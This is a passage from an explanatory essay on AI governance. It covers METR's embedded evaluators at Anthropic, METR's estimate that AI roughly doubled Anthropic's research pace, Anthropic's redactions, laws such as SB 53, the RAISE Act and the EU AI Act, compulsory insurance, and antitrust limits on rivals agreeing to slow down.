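METR still can't see customers' data, legally privileged material or, in general, the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed.

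Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks. But banks don't choose their examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators shouldn't own the company's shares or depend on it financially. For now, Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, directly, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, though the company thinks a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for this work.

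OpenAI had promised similar access but not yet provided it when UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* covered the announcement. OpenAI's closest equivalent was the pilot review of its internal systems that METR and Redwood published a week later. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all let METR assess them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but an assessment lasting a few weeks is a much smaller concession than permanent employee-level access.

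### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

METR's largest study of Anthropic estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It began before the six evaluators moved in and was separate from their work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

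METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees had estimated that its latest model made them up to 12 times as productive.

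METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

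McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive. Keeping it secret protects Anthropic's lead and may slow a dangerous race, so outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, although METR was unsure how to interpret much of what it saw.

Even so, the public learned something it couldn't have learned from Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

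Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a danger threshold. METR said Anthropic's public report "overall understates" how much AI development was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra later wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

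METR published both reports on 5 November, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic could have chosen a better time for the company or reported a more favorable number.

Preparing transcripts for an evaluator can also help a company find incidents it missed, even before the evaluator reads anything. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed some that its first search for break-ins had missed. They contained the fourth incident, which dated from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

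### Is METR too close and too small?

Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic. METR and many of Anthropic's early staff came from the same AI safety movement. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which received about $1.5 million in 2022 on the recommendation of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. One of Open Philanthropy's leaders at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

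METR says it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. It does accept free use of their models, which it also needs for its own research, and it could lose that access by annoying them.

METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence. Together with the November findings, this makes it hard to argue that METR won't criticise Anthropic. METR could still share Anthropic's assumptions, such as the belief that a careful company should stay at the frontier, and a review of a survey wouldn't reveal that.

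The complaint about size is harder to answer. The security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that employee-level access gives evaluators as much to read as employees have, and that a small team will leave something unreviewed. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or nearly 900 for each evaluator. The November study took roughly half a year of one person's work to answer a single question, and could only narrow the answer to between 1.3 and 3.

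The six evaluators can choose what to check, so they don't have to read everything, and an employee who is worried about a test result can now tell an outsider who works on site. Krell himself said he would rather have the team than not. But he wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capabilities, and Anthropic's other evaluators start with less access and weaker rights to publish.

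METR also has no power to stop anything. It can tell the public that Anthropic is speeding up, but Anthropic decides what to do about it.

### What the laws require and punish

Laws can attach a penalty to what evaluators and employees discover. The table compares three that apply to frontier developers.

| Law | Main duties | Largest penalties | Protection for staff who report |
|---|---|---|---|
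| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a frontier safety policy and follow it; report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation | Covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks; large developers need an anonymous internal channel |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None of its own, though the state has a general whistleblower law |
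| European Union's AI Act | Test the most capable models, reduce severe risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU whistleblower rules cover breaches of the act |

These laws mostly change the reputational incentive. When every large developer must report its accidents, a company that reports one no longer looks worse than a rival that kept quiet. SB 53 also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes ethics washing legally risky.

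The American fines are too small to change the commercial incentive much. With revenue of $81 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. To change Calder's decision, a fine would have to be certain and exceed the $35 million it gained by launching early. Europe's fines are large enough to matter, since 3% of Anthropic's revenue is about $2.4 billion. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model. SB 53 doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model if the company has published the required documents and followed its own policy.

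SB 53 would probably give the head of Calder's review team some protection. Calder couldn't lawfully punish her for telling California's attorney general about the shortened test if she had good reason to believe it created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. An engineer on the product team who noticed the same danger might not qualify, because assessing risk isn't part of his job. The act wouldn't protect either of them if they told a journalist. It also doesn't help much with a complaint like Jacob Coxon's, which is about a plan the company openly admits to.

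Developers object that different rules in different states are expensive to follow and may soon be out of date. Cost is a weak objection for large companies but a stronger one for smaller developers, which is why SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million a year. The risk of outdated rules is real, and it may explain why the American laws mostly let companies write their own safety policies, although this also lets them write undemanding ones.

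### Who writes the rules?

The federal government could replace state laws with one national standard (pre-emption). This would be simpler, and a strong standard would stop developers from gaining an advantage by being careless, but a weak one could remove the few duties they have. In 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a broad act of Congress could displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and other state measures, such as Illinois's SB 315.

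In autumn 2026, the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft would have overridden part of state law on AI safety. It would also have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request.

thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defending the draft bill. He said pre-emption should be narrow and come only with a very strong federal standard. States would keep their rules on whistleblowers, child protection and liability, and Anthropic planned to make clearer that they could also regulate evaluators and a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members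 of Congress wouldn't support any bill that left regulation unconstrained.

thezvi replied that this wasn't a very strong standard, and that a company which circulates a bill is showing Congress what it wants, so later bargaining would start from a weak position. Nathan Calvin, the critic who had complained about Anthropic's letter to Congress, thought that the draft set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model and seemed designed to stop states from doing so.

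Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. But in a reply that thezvi also reproduces, he pointed out that the company had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. In June he had called for governments to have the power to block releases, and critics had attacked him for it. This is good evidence that Anthropic wants some regulation. It doesn't show that Anthropic would choose rules that burden it more than they burden its rivals, so the draft has to be judged by its wording.

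Companies also try to influence who writes the laws. In 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. It first targeted Alex Bores, the New York politician who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta set up its own political groups and spent more than $20 million that year lobbying the federal government on AI and many other subjects. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

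Brockman and Anthropic may both believe their side is better for the country. But political spending is also cheap for companies of this size. If a law cost each of ten developers as much as Calder's delay, they would lose $450 million in total, so spending $100 million to prevent it would be a good investment. The people the law would protect have no similar fund, because each has little to gain and most don't know they are at risk.

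### When would an insurer make a developer safer?

Liability changes the commercial incentive more directly than a small fine because it makes a company pay for the harm it causes. It works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose the law made Calder liable for all $10 billion of damage from an attack using Wren, but Calder owned only $1 billion. Calder could lose at most $1 billion, so a 1 in 100 chance of an attack would cost it $10 million on average, still much less than the $45 million cost of waiting.

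Compulsory insurance could give AI companies more reason to prevent accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that insurance has two opposite effects. It creates moral hazard, meaning that a company has less reason to be careful when someone else will pay for its accidents. But it also gives the insurer a reason to prevent those accidents, which it can do by inspecting the company, charging more for risky conduct, making the company pay part of each loss, or refusing coverage. Insurance makes people safer only if the insurer's efforts reduce risk more than moral hazard increases it.

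Suppose Calder had to insure against the whole $10 billion. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, an insurer that had read the review team's findings would charge $100 million to cover a launch next Monday, and almost nothing once the team had removed the risk. Waiting would then cost Calder $45 million and save it $100 million. But an insurer that hadn't read the findings might charge the same price in both cases. Calder would then save nothing on insurance by waiting, and it would also lose its existing $10 million incentive to be careful, because the insurer would pay for the damage from an attack.

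Trout concludes that insurers can improve safety most in preventing rare catastrophes that hurt people who aren't customers, which markets do the least to prevent. Customers already punish careless companies for ordinary product failures. Overconfidence also matters more for rare disasters, because founders who have never had one may not believe they will, and an insurer has less reason to share their optimism.

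Insurers have bad incentives too. If several compete for a developer's business, they may underprice their policies to win it, or accept a completed checklist as proof of safety. Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks at a few major developers, with a single specialised insurer covering them all. Ideally this would be a mutual, which the insured companies own together. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so would want the insurer to inspect the others thoroughly. The rules would forbid a company from insuring itself through a subsidiary, since it would still bear its own losses.

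He also argues that insurance works best when the developer alone is responsible and has to pay even if nobody proves it was careless. That would avoid long disputes about whether the developer, the customer or the business in between caused the harm.

Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to appear unless governments require it. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks and might benefit from more demand for insurance, though he says it didn't fund the research. His argument is based on economic theory and on other industries, and the obvious objection is that nobody knows how to price a catastrophe that has never happened. Even a rough price could be better than the current situation, in which companies pay nothing for the risk of causing damage that exceeds their assets.

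A catastrophe could also cost more than the whole insurance industry could pay, as Anthropic warned its investors. American nuclear operators must buy insurance and share the cost of a serious accident at any operator's plant, but the law limits the total, so the public could have to bear the rest. A developer's insurance would also have a limit, and above it Calder would again be risking other people's money. If an AI system killed everyone, no one would be left to make a claim, so insurance could help only by making developers more careful beforehand.

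### Could rivals agree to slow down?

The main cost of waiting is the business a company loses to rivals that don't wait, and an agreement could remove that cost. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor or evaluator, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

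The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It may make refusing all outside evaluation more embarrassing, and it brought in Meta and xAI, which have otherwise promised less than their rivals. But it doesn't require anyone to delay a model, so it leaves the commercial race unchanged. According to Calvin, Anthropic commented after the signing that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination within the industry to slow the improvement of AI models, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic took the first step alone but made the second conditional on its rivals joining. The call to slow down therefore changes nothing until several companies act together, and each can honestly say that it is waiting for the others.

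OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, supported the call to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train their models, so it has a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees had asked for government help with pacing AI development, and American and Chinese officials have begun to discuss AI accidents, but neither effort has produced a binding limit on developers.

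Even willing companies would have to agree on what to measure. METR needed eleven weeks to estimate Anthropic's pace of development, with the company's cooperation, and its estimate ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. If Anthropic had agreed to go no faster than 1.5 times that rate, nobody could have shown whether it was complying. Computing power is easier to count, but METR was confident that faster growth in training runs hadn't caused Anthropic's speedup. Limiting that growth could slow development, but it wouldn't cover the change that worried METR most, AI doing more of the research.

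Competition law is a further obstacle. American and European law restrict agreements between competitors that limit what they offer customers, and a joint promise to delay new models might count as one. Good intentions aren't a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding. The association had argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that it couldn't justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

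Authorities have good reason to be suspicious, because companies can use the language of responsibility to protect their profits, and can even agree with each other to be less responsible. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. If AI developers agreed not to adopt any safeguard before their competitors did, that would be harmful in the same way.

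Competition law allows each company to decide on its own to delay a model, and companies can usually share information about software weaknesses or agree on a testing method. A joint pause is legally riskier, and a company that publicly offers to slow down if its rivals do might also attract the authorities' attention. Governments can reduce that risk by ordering the pause or giving the companies legal protection. American law already allows the president to approve some voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and to give participants a legal defence against competition claims. Companies that want to slow down together therefore probably need the president's help, but he has said that he opposes anything that would "stifle" AI.

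The table sets the four remedies against the three incentives.

| Remedy | Commercial incentive | National incentive | Reputational incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Weak effect, unless customers, investors or insurers act on the findings | Could help countries check each other, if they let evaluators in | Strong effect, because false claims become easier to expose, though redactions limit this |
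| Law | Large fines and orders to withdraw a model could outweigh the gain from launching early, but American fines are too small | Weak effect, because governments that fear falling behind write weaker laws | Compulsory reporting removes much of the penalty for honesty |
| Liability and insurance | Strong effect if the insurer inspects developers and charges careless ones more | Little effect, and domestic developers may complain that foreign rivals don't pay | A high premium could warn the public about a careless developer |
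| Agreement between rivals | Removes the cost of waiting alone, if everyone joins and can check the others | Works fully only if foreign developers join too | A company that pauses with its rivals doesn't look as though it is falling behind |
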